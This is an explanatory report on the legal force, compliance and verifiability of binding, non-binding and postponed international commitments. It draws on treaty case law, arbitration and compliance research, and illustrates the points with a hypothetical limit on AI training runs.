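# Postponed and non-binding commitments in AI governance: legal force, compliance and verification

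## What makes a commitment binding, non-binding or postponed

International commitments are promises about future conduct that governments make to one another. Some are treaties, which create duties under international law. Others are joint statements, memoranda or declarations, which may carry great political weight without creating a legal duty. Companies make similar promises to governments and to the public. Promises about AI safety often take a form that no court can enforce, or leave the substance for the parties to settle later. Trade negotiators have used both approaches for decades. Whether such a promise is legally binding, whether its makers keep it, and whether it changes what they would otherwise have done are three separate questions.

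Suppose that two governments want to limit large training runs, the long computations by which developers (companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models) produce a new model. Their negotiators might write the promise in any of these forms:

- "Each Party shall prohibit training runs in its territory above 10²⁶ operations."
- "The participants intend to keep training runs in their territory below 10²⁶ operations."
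- "The Parties shall consult next year on limits to large training runs."

In a treaty, the sentence with "shall prohibit" is a binding commitment. The parties intend to create a legal obligation, and a government that fails to prohibit larger runs breaks international law. The sentence with "intend" uses the same figure, but in a joint statement it is a non-binding commitment. A government that ignores it may suffer politically or commercially, but it does not break the law.

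A promise to consult on a limit on training runs is a postponed commitment, because it leaves the limit itself for later. If a treaty says the parties "shall consult", a government that refuses to meet is in breach, but there is no limit in the meantime and the parties need never agree on one. If the text says they "intend to consult", even the talks are optional. A commitment can therefore be postponed, non-binding or both, depending on what the parties have settled and whether it has legal force.

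### Intention, wording and circumstances

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) is the main written statement of the rules on treaties, and courts apply parts of it as custom even between states that it does not bind. In a boundary dispute between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, the International Court of Justice (2025), the UN's court for disputes between states, drew on the Convention's definition of a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. The document can have any name, but the parties must intend to bind themselves legally.

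Judges look for that intention in the document's terms and the circumstances in which the parties drew it up. The Court cited several earlier cases for this method, including its 1978 judgment in *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf*, between Greece and Turkey. Judges may also consider what the parties did afterwards. No piece of evidence has a fixed weight. Several signs that point the same way can count for more than any one of them, and long, consistent conduct by both parties can count for more than conduct by one.

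In the Gabon case, the International Court of Justice gave more weight to the two states' conduct than to the wording of their text. Gabon relied on a text known as the Bata Convention, which it said the presidents of Gabon and Equatorial Guinea had signed in 1974. The text had a preamble, ten articles and a clause on entry into force. In it, each state "cedes" land to the other and both "recognize" who owns certain islands, and the Court accepted that such verbs suggest legal obligation. Equatorial Guinea answered that the text also called for further agreements, and that the two governments had gone on negotiating over the same boundaries for almost three decades without invoking it. Gabon replied that later conduct cannot call clear terms into question. The Court found that neither state had ever given effect to the provisions or treated them as binding, and held by fourteen votes to one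 that the document had never been a treaty.

Registration with the UN does not determine whether a document is a binding treaty. Under the UN Charter, states register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, and Gabon registered the Bata text in 2004. The Secretariat explained at the time that accepting a document does not make it a treaty. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), on which Gabon relied, the Court held that an agreement registered late or never "remains no less binding".

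For the wording itself, the fullest practical guide comes from the law professor Duncan Hollis, who drafted guidelines for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, a legal advisory body of the Organization of American States. Hollis (2020), in *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*, sorted agreements into treaties, contracts (which bind under national law or some other law outside the international system) and "political commitments", which rest on politics or morality alone. He then listed the language that usually goes with a treaty and with a political commitment. A selection:

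| Feature | Suggests a treaty | Suggests a non-binding text |
|---|---|---|
| Title | treaty, convention, agreement, protocol | understanding, arrangement, declaration, statement of intent |
| Name for the signatories | parties | participants |
| Verbs | shall, must, agree, undertake | should, seek, intend, expect |
| Closing clauses | entry into force, termination, compulsory dispute settlement | coming into effect, differences, modifications |

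These words are evidence of whether a commitment is binding, but none of them settles the question alone. Drafters can also weaken a strong verb. Hollis gives "shall work towards" as an example of a softened "shall", and "will endeavour" goes further by dropping "shall". A government that "shall work towards" a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations has promised at most effort, so a run of twice that size would not by itself prove a breach.

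Hollis also found that states and tribunals differ over how to treat a text whose wording conflicts with other evidence of what the parties meant. Some apply what he calls the intent test, under which the parties' manifest intention prevails, while others apply an objective test that gives priority to the text and its subject matter. The two tests usually lead to the same answer, but the Bata text would have stood a better chance of being held binding under the objective test, and Gabon made a similar argument. Since the Court put intention first and inferred it largely from conduct, a government that wants certainty has good reason to follow Hollis's advice and state in the document whether it is binding. One of his model clauses provides that the text "is not binding under international law".

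### The International Law Commission's project

The International Law Commission, which the UN General Assembly established in 1947 to help develop and codify international law, is now considering how much such a clause settles, among other questions. The Commission took up non-binding agreements in 2023 and appointed the French lawyer Mathias Forteau to lead the work. About thirty states had spoken on the idea in the General Assembly's legal committee in 2022, and only Argentina opposed it, arguing that case law already supplied the criteria. Forteau (2024), in *First report on non-legally binding international agreements*, aimed to clarify the nature and possible legal effects of these agreements without making them binding or restricting their use.

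Santalova, who assisted the Russian member of the International Law Commission (ILC), reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that the Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions at its 2026 session. Under the draft, an agreement is binding only if its participants share an intention to be legally bound, which must be judged case by case. An express statement in the text that the agreement is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended.

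The word "normally" was a compromise. Forteau had proposed that an express statement by all the parties should be sufficient. In *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, his statement as chair of the drafting committee, Fife (2026) explained that members hesitated because other provisions might contradict such a clause, for instance by sending disputes to a tribunal. Members did not agree that the clause should create a legal presumption. They also cautioned against inferring that a text without such a clause must be binding.

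The draft does not yet include the list of indicators, which is the part negotiators would use most. Forteau is due to propose this counterpart to Hollis's table in 2027. Members disagree about how much to build on the Gabon judgment. The International Law Commission recorded in 2025 that Forteau told a working group the judgment appeared to confirm his approach. But several members, including Fife, warned that the Court had faced a different question, which was whether the Bata text was a treaty or merely a draft of one.

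Some documents also contain both binding and non-binding commitments. Santalova reports an example raised in the debate, the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct, a regional instrument against piracy. The amendment is expressly non-binding except for one provision, which creates a duty to consult. Forteau had written that any binding provision turns the whole agreement into a treaty, and has said that he will deal with such exceptions in the commentary.

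A non-binding agreement can still have legal consequences. For example, it can help a court interpret a treaty between the same states, as Fife noted, and it may have binding effects under a participant's national law.

### Side agreements and company pledges

A side agreement is a letter, memorandum or separate accord that the parties conclude alongside a main agreement. It can be binding or non-binding, and its form does not show which. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026) in a dispute between Rwanda and the United Kingdom covers the background and presents a hard case.

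In April 2022 the British and Rwandan governments signed a memorandum on sending asylum seekers from Britain to Rwanda. The memorandum was not binding in international law, and the governments set out the related payments in an exchange of diplomatic notes the same day. They signed a treaty on the scheme in December 2023 and fixed the payments under it in another exchange of notes in June 2024. Both sides accepted that the 2024 notes had created obligations to pay.

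The dispute was about a third exchange of notes. In November 2024, after a change of government, Britain asked Rwanda to forgo two payments of £50 million, and Rwanda replied that the proposed arrangements were "acceptable". In February 2025, on the day Britain announced measures against Rwanda over the conflict in eastern Congo, Rwanda declared the arrangement rescinded, and it later claimed the money. Britain still owed the payments as they fell due if the notes were only a political understanding, but if they were binding, they had amended the payment schedule and Rwanda could not withdraw its consent.

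Although trained diplomats had drafted the notes over several weeks, the tribunal could not tell from the text alone whether they were binding. By Hollis's list, the wording is mixed. The British note proposed that Rwanda "agrees" to the change, which is treaty language, but also that the exchange would record an "understanding" and "come into effect", which is not. The arbitrators therefore considered the circumstances. In its own record of a call between ministers, Rwanda noted that the British draft, once Rwanda approved it, "would be legally binding for both parties". Rwanda had also proposed the wording under which Britain would make no further payments into the fund, and had raised no objection about the schedule for three months. The tribunal held by majority that the notes bound both states. One of its three members, Abdel Wahab (2026), disagreed in *Dissenting and Separate Opinion*.

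These tests do not apply to a company's pledge. Treaties are agreements between states and other bodies with standing in international law, which a developer lacks. The Commission's drafters removed the phrase "other entities" from their text because, as Fife explained, readers might think it included private entities. A policy that a developer publishes on its own is not an agreement, since an agreement needs the consent of at least one other party. If a developer and a government both sign a text, it may be a contract under national law, or a political commitment in Hollis's broad sense. A legislature can also give a company's promise legal force by statute.

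### Compliance, effect and durability

The legal status of a promise does not determine its results. Compliance means acting as the parties promised. Britain did not make the £50 million payment originally scheduled for April 2025, but in the majority's view it still complied, because by then the amended notes no longer required the payment.

The effect of a promise is the difference between what a party does and what it would have done otherwise. A country whose largest data centre could not carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations would comply with the hypothetical limit, but the limit would have no effect on it. If a country had planned a run five times the limit and cut it to twice the limit because of the promise, the promise would have had an effect even though the country broke it.

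A commitment is durable if compliance lasts after the promise becomes burdensome to keep, or after the government or the company's management changes. The asylum scheme failed this test within weeks. The treaty entered into force on 25 April 2024, Britain voted in a new government on 4 July, and on 8 July that government told Rwanda it had no further removals scheduled. The tribunal noted that the treaty had never obliged Britain to request any transfers. Although the scheme was set out in a treaty, each new British government could therefore choose whether to carry out transfers, its central activity.

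### Legal force, content and verifiability

A binding promise can be vague. Article 19 of the 2023 treaty between Britain and Rwanda provided that the parties "shall make arrangements" for Britain to resettle "a portion" of Rwanda's most vulnerable refugees, with no number and no date. Both governments accepted that this obliged them to negotiate in good faith. Because the article gave no number, Rwanda based its compensation claim on a figure of 300 people, which it took from the payment notes, where it referred to transfers from Britain to Rwanda. The Burundi Times reported in *Rwanda fails to secure £100 million from UK in asylum deal dispute* that the tribunal rejected this claim along with Rwanda's others. The 2022 memorandum was not binding, yet it specified payments of £240 million in the first year, £100 million in the second and £50 million in each of the next three.

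Verifiability is the extent to which others can establish whether a party kept its commitment, and it varies independently of both. Rwanda could see whether a British payment had arrived, whatever the legal status of the document behind it. It was harder for Britain to see how Rwanda used the money, and in early 2025 British officials were still raising the matter of a Rwandan report on the use of £20 million.

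The hypothetical limit on training runs has a similar gap. Even if a treaty set the limit at exactly 10²⁶ operations, neither government could tell whether a run in the other's data centres had exceeded it without access to computing records or some other means of measurement. A developer's non-binding pledge to publish its safety test results on the day it releases a model is much easier to check. Anyone can see whether the developer has published results, but not whether it left some out.

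## Why promises are kept when no court enforces them

Rwanda could take its claim for the British payments to arbitrators, but most agreements between states, including treaties, contain no mandatory procedure for settling disputes, according to *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman, 2003). Governments therefore often keep binding and non-binding promises because of the same pressures, from other governments and from people at home.

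### Pressures from abroad and at home

A government that breaks a promise may find others slow to accept its next one. The political scientist Charles Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, compared reputation to a performance bond, the money a builder forfeits if it fails to finish the work. A state with a poor record has no such bond to offer, so its partners will want collateral or close monitoring instead. Lipson found that nineteenth-century governments in default on foreign loans moved to settle with their old creditors when they considered borrowing again. By the same logic, a government that expects to need little from its partners has less to fear from a bad reputation.

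A breach damages a state's reputation only if others hear of it. Brewster (2013) cites the argument that a central body for trade disputes makes cheating more damaging to the violator, even if the body cannot authorise sanctions, because it spreads news of violations to all members. Scholars usually measure reputational damage by the future treaties the violator is likely to be shut out of. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (Blandford, 2011) also considers the possibility that other states may come to see the violator as a security threat.

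Reciprocity puts more direct pressure on a government, which keeps its promise so that its partners will keep theirs. In the last years of the Bretton Woods system, which tied other currencies to the dollar and the dollar to gold, European central banks tacitly agreed not to convert their main dollar holdings into gold. Lipson recounts that Germany and France abandoned this commitment because they believed the United States had abandoned its own commitment to restrain inflation and avoid large external deficits. The system then collapsed.

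Reciprocity lasted longer with SALT II, a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons. The US Senate never approved it, and Ronald Reagan campaigned against it before he became president. Yet in 1982 he promised not to undercut existing arms agreements "so long as the Soviet Union shows equal restraint". As Lipson relates, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985, but the United States exceeded the treaty's overall ceilings only in December 1986, a year after the treaty would have expired. Even then, it defended the step as a sanction for Soviet violations. Lawyers could argue that Reagan's pledge was binding, but no court was going to enforce it.

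Governments can also link a promise to other deals, so that breaking it would hurt their interests in another field. In 1989 the members of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species banned commercial trade in ivory. Under the convention, any member could enter a reservation and legally continue trading. Japan, a major importer, gave up this right after the United States hinted at trade sanctions and other members threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. The head of Japan's Environment Agency said that the country wanted "to avoid isolation in the international community". Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes describe this case in their 1993 article "On Compliance", which Simmons and Steinberg (2007) included in *International Law and International Relations*.

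Some of the pressure comes from a government's own officials. Chayes and Chayes cite the trade lawyer Robert Hudec on the early years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main set of world trade rules before the World Trade Organization opened in 1995. For most of the first decade, the officials who met under GATT were largely the people who had drafted it, and a violation would have embarrassed them personally. Officials also follow existing rules out of routine, because reconsidering every decision takes time and staff. Outside government, campaign groups may press for stricter compliance than the states want, especially on the environment and human rights.

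Domestic groups can also hinder cooperation. In a 2000 article in the same collection, Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin warned that stricter trade law changes which groups mobilise at home, and that this may make further liberalisation harder.

### Why governments choose informal agreements

Governments often choose informal agreements even though this makes their promises less credible. Lipson's reasons were that an informal agreement avoids a visible national pledge and the need for ratification, can be made quickly and quietly, and is easier to change or renounce. SALT II took seven years to negotiate and still failed in the Senate. By 1991 the United States and the European Community had dropped the idea of a treaty on mergers and competition, which would have needed the approval of Congress and the member states. They discussed regular meetings and exchanges of information instead.

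During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States secretly let the Soviet Union know that it expected to remove its own missiles from Turkey. An informal commitment was attractive because it could be kept secret, so the concession did little harm to the American reputation for firmness. Some historians have argued the missiles would soon have gone anyway, in which case the promise had no effect on American conduct. Lipson thought the missiles were part of the bargain but doubted that they had changed Soviet behaviour much.

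Informal commitments are less credible than treaties because states openly stake their reputation on a treaty and stake less of it on an informal text. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, described "hard" law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party has authority to interpret or apply. Softer arrangements relax one or more of these features. A binding treaty with vague duties is therefore soft in their sense, and states may sensibly prefer one in some circumstances.

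Guzman explained the choice of a weak agreement by the losses that follow a breach. If a supplier breaks a contract and pays $1 million in damages, the customer receives the money, so the two firms together lose little beyond legal fees. If a state breaks a treaty, its reputation suffers, but its partner gains little or nothing from that. A treaty, a tribunal and a monitoring system all make a breach less likely, but they also increase the parties' combined losses if one occurs. Negotiators therefore have a reason to keep an agreement weak if they think one of them may have to break it. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) presents this explanation alongside others, one of which is that some agreements need no penalty because they only coordinate states that have no wish to cheat.

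Domestic politics may also explain part of the pattern. In Opinio Juris' *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008), the law professor Kal Raustiala found some support for the idea that governments make "real" treaties because domestic groups demand them. He noted that non-binding agreements seem most common in technical fields where such groups have little presence. But he doubted that these groups know as little about international law as the argument requires.

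### An illustrative condition for compliance

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these pressures combine. Suppose a government has accepted the ceiling of 10²⁶ operations on training runs and is tempted to allow one larger run. It would gain g once by cheating. With probability p its partners catch it, and it then loses L in every later period, for example because they stop cooperating or refuse it other deals.

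The government cares less about later losses than about present ones. If its discount factor d is 0.9, a loss of 1 in the next period counts as 0.9 today, a loss of 1 in the period after that counts as 0.81, and so on. A permanent loss of L therefore counts as L × (d + d² + d³ + …), which adds up to L × d/(1 − d). Since the government expects to suffer this loss only with probability p, it complies if

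g ≤ p × L × d/(1 − d)

The right-hand side is the limit on the temptation the promise can withstand. The chance of getting caught is p = s × v, where s is the probability that the text is definite enough for partners to recognise a breach, and v is the probability that they observe the conduct. Together, s and v represent the promise's verifiability.

| Case | g | s | v | L | d | Limit | Complies? |
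|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear promise | 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.86 | Yes |
| Postponed content | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | No |
| Weaker sanctions | 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.92 | No |
| Weaker sanctions, better observation | 4 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.62 | Yes |
| Postponed content, better observation | 4 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.57 | No |
| Larger gain from cheating | 8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.86 | No |
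| Less weight on the future | 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.16 | No |

For the clear promise, p is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and d/(1 − d) is 9, which gives a limit of 4.86. The gain from cheating is only 4, so the government complies.

A non-binding agreement can be modelled as one with weaker sanctions, since Guzman assumes that, other things equal, a state loses less by breaking it than by breaking a treaty. If the sanction L falls from 1 to 0.6 and partners can see 60 per cent of the government's conduct, the government cheats. If they can see 95 per cent, it complies, so better observation can make up for a lack of legal force.

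Observation is much less useful when the parties have postponed deciding what a promise requires. Economists would call such a promise an incomplete contract. If the text says only that the parties will discuss a ceiling next year, inspectors may see a run of 10²⁷ operations and still be unable to call it a breach. Even perfect observation would raise the limit only to 2.7, well short of 4.

The last two rows of the table show how a promise can become harder to keep over time. The gain from cheating may grow, perhaps because a rival is about to release a better model. At g = 8 the government would cheat even if its partners saw 95 per cent of its conduct, since the limit on g would then be 7.70. A government that expects to lose the next election may also put less weight on losses that its successor will bear. With the other numbers in the first row unchanged, the government complies only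 if its discount factor is at least about 0.88.

These results depend on the numbers chosen. If g were 1, the government would comply in all the other cases in the table, including those with postponed content. The model also assumes that partners are willing to punish and never relent. If they resumed normal relations after five periods, the limit for the clear promise would fall from 4.86 to 1.99. The calculation leaves out false accusations, repeated undetected cheating, any sense of duty, and the military or commercial secrets that inspection may expose. It treats s and v as independent, although a clear rule also makes it easier for inspectors to know what to look for.

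A change in the rules for oil tankers raised both s and v. From 1954 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea with its ballast water. Tightening the limits achieved little, because it was hard to measure what a ship had discharged. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep the water away from the oil. This was expensive for the owners, but port authorities could easily check it. Chayes and Chayes report that compliance was close to 100 per cent.

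### Ambiguity, incapacity and shallow promises

In the model, every breach is a decision to cheat. Chayes and Chayes thought such decisions were rare. In their view, most apparent breaches arise because the text is ambiguous, because a government lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or because social and economic changes take time.

Chayes and Chayes's best evidence on capacity comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their consumption of the chemicals it restricts. Most of those that had not were developing countries, and an expert group concluded that they lacked the knowledge to collect the data. Technical assistance could help them do so, but a heavier penalty would not have. Chayes and Chayes favoured better procedures for settling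 disputes over meaning, aid for countries that lack capacity, and greater transparency. They wanted to keep sanctions for egregious cases because they are costly and hard to organise.

Governments sometimes exploit ambiguity deliberately, as one of their own examples shows. GATT prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their sales to the United States. Washington imposed no official quota, so it could claim to have followed the letter of the rule. A government that wants room to evade a promise may also prefer vague wording from the start, which means that, in the model's terms, the parties partly choose s themselves.

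Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally high but disputed the reason. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and his colleagues compare these states to school orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsal time. The orchestras may make as few mistakes as before if they switch to easier pieces, but that does not show that rehearsals are useless. Similarly, high compliance without enforcement may only mean that governments promise what they can easily deliver.

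They called a treaty "deep" to the extent that complying with it would change what states do. They modelled two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without cooperation. As the agreed tariff cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of a two-period return to high tariffs can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of a permanent return cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they illustrate the claim that deeper promises need heavier penalties.

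Both superpowers largely stayed within SALT II's overall ceilings for years without ratification. But as Downs and colleagues point out, the treaty allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, and its limits closely matched what both sides were already planning to build. The superpowers' high compliance is therefore weak evidence that the promise restrained them. Downs and colleagues make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol, since most of the early cuts in emissions came before governments had ratified it.

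They also found breaches that neither ambiguity nor incapacity can explain. The Washington Naval Treaty, which restricted the size of warships between the world wars, allowed the parties to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came closer to 36,000. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. Detection alone would not have been enough, because the model's L depends on how partners respond.

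The two sides differ most over whether promises can become more demanding without stronger enforcement. Chayes and Chayes saw a modest first promise as a useful way to build agreement. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, required only cooperation on matters such as research. Two years later, as scientists came to agree on the damage, the Montreal Protocol required countries to halve their consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out.

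Downs and colleagues used trade to argue the opposite. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members had authorised retaliation only once in its history. The agreement that created the WTO cut trade barriers further and made retaliation automatic unless all members objected. Downs and colleagues doubted that governments would have accepted the deeper cuts without this protection against cheating. But Goldstein and Martin observed that the weaker GATT system had been enough to sustain widespread liberalisation.

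States may expect punishment for breaking an agreement even when it contains no written penalties, because their partners can retaliate anyway. *What's left out and why?* therefore examines formal agreements that seem to need punishment provisions but lack them, to see whether states left the punishment informal.

The START arms control agreement is a harder case for Downs and colleagues. It cut American and Soviet nuclear warheads by about 40 per cent, and they accepted that it appeared deep although it had no enforcement provisions. But the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so they doubted that its earlier arms production still showed what it would have done without the treaty.

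## Promises to consult or negotiate later

In the calculation above, postponing a promise's content made the promise much weaker. A government can still break a binding duty to negotiate by refusing to talk, and international courts have had to decide what else the duty requires.

### What a duty to negotiate requires

Before the First World War, a railway ran through the Russian Empire from Vilna (now Vilnius) to the port of Libau. The war destroyed a section that later straddled the border between Poland and Lithuania. Polish forces occupied Vilna in 1920, and Lithuania, which claimed the city, refused to restore its part of the line. In December 1927 the Council of the League of Nations adopted a resolution recommending that the two governments start direct negotiations. Both governments took part in adopting it, but their talks the next year made no progress on the railway.

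In *Railway Traffic between Lithuania and Poland* (1931), Poland argued that Lithuania, by accepting a resolution that "recommends" talks, had promised to reach an agreement and therefore to reopen a ruined railway line. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, disagreed. Although the resolution was only a recommendation, the court held that accepting it bound both governments to open negotiations and "pursue them as far as possible, with a view to concluding agreements". But "an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach an agreement", so Lithuania did not have to restore the line.

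In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), the International Court of Justice said more about what good faith requires in negotiations. West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the seabed. Its neighbours wanted lines equidistant from the coasts, which would have given Germany a small share because its coast curves inwards. The Court held that this method did not bind Germany, and told the three states to negotiate boundaries on equitable principles. The negotiations had to be meaningful, which they would not be if a state insisted on its own position without contemplating any change to it. The three states signed boundary treaties in 1971.

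The duty therefore concerns how governments behave in the talks. A government may comply even if it studies every proposal and rejects them all, but not if it had decided in advance never to change its position. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which of these happened.

A state must also have accepted the duty. Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879 and accepted the loss in a 1904 treaty. The International Court of Justice recounted in *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018) that the two governments have since discussed a new outlet to the sea many times. In February 1975 their presidents declared at Charaña that they had resolved to continue a dialogue on matters such as "the landlocked situation that affects Bolivia". That December, Chile offered a strip of land along its border with Peru in exchange for an equal area of Bolivian territory. Chile sought Peru's consent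 under a 1929 protocol. Peru proposed that all three countries share sovereignty over part of the area, but neither Bolivia nor Chile accepted. In June 1977 the Bolivian and Chilean foreign ministers committed themselves to bringing the negotiation "to a happy end as soon as possible". Bolivia suspended diplomatic relations nine months later. Further rounds failed in 1987 and 2011.

Bolivia asked the Court in 2013 to declare that Chile had to negotiate sovereign access to the sea. It relied mainly on agreements, declarations and other acts by Chile. According to the law firm Fietta, it also pleaded acquiescence (consent inferred from silence), estoppel (a rule that can stop a state from going back on its word after another has relied on it), legitimate expectations and the UN Charter. The Court rejected every ground by twelve votes to three, according to MercoPress's *Chile cannot be forced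 to negotiate a Bolivian sovereign access* (2018). The Court looked for an intention to be bound, as it later did in the Gabon case, and found that Chile had shown only a willingness to talk.

Lithuania was obliged to negotiate because it had accepted a resolution, but Chile had no such obligation despite decades of talks and joint statements. Governments that want a duty to negotiate should therefore write it down. The Chile ruling also makes it safer to explore an idea informally, because officials would be warier of meeting if each meeting could add to a legal obligation.

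### A clause on faster tariff cuts

Trade agreements often do state the duty. The United Kingdom and New Zealand signed one in February 2022 that removes tariffs on a schedule, in some cases over several years. Article 2.6 of the goods chapter, which the UK government published as *Chapter 2* (2022), covers what happens if either government wants to remove them faster.

Its opening paragraph provides that "At the request of a Party, the Parties shall consult to consider accelerating" the removal of customs duties. Either government can therefore insist on talks, but the two need only "consider" faster cuts. This is a weaker obligation than the one in the railway case, which was to pursue talks with a view to an agreement. A government could comply in a single meeting by hearing the request and explaining why it preferred the existing schedule. The paragraph also sets no deadline for a reply,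 although the same chapter gives each government 60 days to answer enquiries about its criteria for granting import licences.

If the consultation succeeds, the agreed rate replaces the one in the schedule once each government has notified the other that it has completed its domestic legal procedures. Either government may also cut its own duties early without asking the other. It can later raise them again, but no higher than the schedule allows for that year.

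Suppose the schedule lowers a 10 per cent duty by two points a year, reaching zero in the fifth year. In the second year, when the scheduled rate is 6 per cent, Britain drops the duty to zero on its own initiative. In the third year, it can raise the duty again, but only up to that year's scheduled rate of 4 per cent. If the two governments had agreed on zero, the new rate would have replaced the schedule and Britain could not have used this right to restore the duty.

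Failed consultations do little harm here because the scheduled cuts go ahead anyway and exporters know the highest duty they can face. The earlier example, a promise to consult on training runs, has no such schedule.

### Why negotiators postpone

*Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (2004), by the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, analyses the choice between settling terms now and leaving them open. It treats a contract as a list of possible outcomes. The parties commit not to consider anything off the list, and later bargain freely over what is on it. A long list lets them adapt to events, while a short one protects a party that has to invest early, because its partner cannot later threaten it with an excluded outcome. The British agreement with New Zealand similarly excludes customs duties above those in its schedule and leaves lower ones open to bargaining.

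Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. A dairy company must spend £6 million on a new plant before it can export, and would then earn £10 million. If the trade agreement leaves open whether there will be border inspections, the importing government can threaten to impose them. If it used that threat to take half of the company's earnings, the company would keep £5 million, less than the plant costs, so it would not build. If the agreement rules out inspections, the company builds the plant and gains £4 million.

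But there is also a probability p of an animal disease outbreak, in which uninspected imports would cost the importing country £30 million. Ruling out inspections then gives the two sides together an expected gain, in millions of pounds, of

10 − 6 − 30p = 4 − 30p

This is positive only if p is below about 13 per cent. If an outbreak is more likely than that, they do better to leave inspections open, even though the company then never builds its plant. Postponement is more attractive when uncertainty is greater, and less attractive when early investment is needed more. Governments have more freedom than the parties in Hart and Moore's model, since they can amend a treaty whenever they all agree. A short list therefore constrains them less, but it also gives investors less protection.

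The work of drafting detailed rules is another reason to postpone negotiations. In *Balancing Sovereignty and Cooperation*, the political scientist Leopoldo Biffi (2025) studied product standards, which governments find harder to negotiate than tariffs because the rules are technical and often opaque to outsiders. His data distinguish 22 types of measure, such as labelling and testing requirements, and 96 product families, which makes 2,112 possible combinations for each country.

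Biffi's main explanation is that parliaments and interest groups can block an agreement most easily before ratification, the formal approval that brings it into force. Negotiators may therefore leave out whatever would provoke a veto and return to it afterwards in committees that attract less attention, a practice Biffi calls "deferred contracting". During talks on a trade agreement between the European Union and Canada, campaigners were watching for looser European limits on pesticide residues in food. The negotiators kept the issue out of the text, and officials took it up again during implementation. Deferred contracting depends on officials making decisions with less public scrutiny, so it reduces accountability even if it increases cooperation.

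His evidence suggests, but does not prove, that governments plan for later bargaining. In a set of environmental agreements from 1945 to 2015, about 80 per cent of the longer ones created an intergovernmental committee, against 56 per cent of the shorter ones. He also reports that 70 per cent of the recorded lobbying of the US Congress over the law implementing the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement came after ratification. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the records run from the last quarter of 2019, when ratification began, to early 2021, and so cover almost no lobbying from before then.

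### Do committees bring countries' rules closer together?

Biffi then tested whether trade agreements with more mechanisms for later negotiation bring countries' product rules closer together. He covered technical standards and food-safety rules in agreements between 1995 and 2020.

Biffi built an index to measure how far each agreement provides for bargaining between the governments themselves. It uses 18 yes-or-no questions, seven on technical standards and eleven on food safety. An agreement gains a point for features such as a food-safety committee, a fixed schedule of meetings, a working group, or a mechanism for issuing recommendations. It loses a point if it has a regional body for settling disputes, and another if it has such a body specifically for technical standards. It gains a point for each of the two fields in which it bars the parties from using formal dispute settlement. Biffi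 scored dispute settlement this way because adjudication hands decisions to outsiders. He compared agreements that scored above the average with those below it.

His measure of regulatory distance starts from a United Nations database of national trade rules. For each of 90 countries (he treated the EU as one), he counted the rules in force each year in each of the 96 product families. He turned the 96 counts into a single score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that compresses many related variables into a few. The score captures about half of the variation in the data. The distance between two countries is the gap between their scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

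The difference-in-differences test compares the change in regulatory distance between two countries after they sign an agreement with the change for comparison pairs over the same years. If the distance fell from 0.30 to 0.27 for pairs with many committees and rose from 0.30 to 0.32 for the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of 0.05. Biffi gave more weight to comparison pairs that had resembled the pairs with many committees during the previous four years. He matched them on regulatory distance, on gaps in national income, democracy and civil society participation, and on whether they had raised concerns at the World Trade Organization (WTO) about each other's rules.

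He found that agreements with above-average scores reduced distance by about 5 per cent within six years of signature, compared with other agreements. The fall became statistically significant only in the third year, about eighteen months after the average agreement was ready to take effect. In the four years before signature he found no significant difference in trend. He also compared both groups with pairs of countries that had no agreement at all:

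| Comparison | Fall in distance within six years | When significant |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring agreements against other agreements | About 5% | From the third year |
| High-scoring agreements against no agreement | Up to 8% | From the third year |
| Low-scoring agreements against no agreement | Up to 4% | From the year of signature |

The delay fits the theory, since officials need time to meet and trade concessions. An alternative measure of distance also showed a fall of up to 5 per cent, but that fall was significant from the first year. The percentages appear to be percentage points on the 0-to-1 scale, because Biffi describes the 1995 gap between Norway and Switzerland as 6 per cent. If so, the main estimate is nearly as large as that gap.

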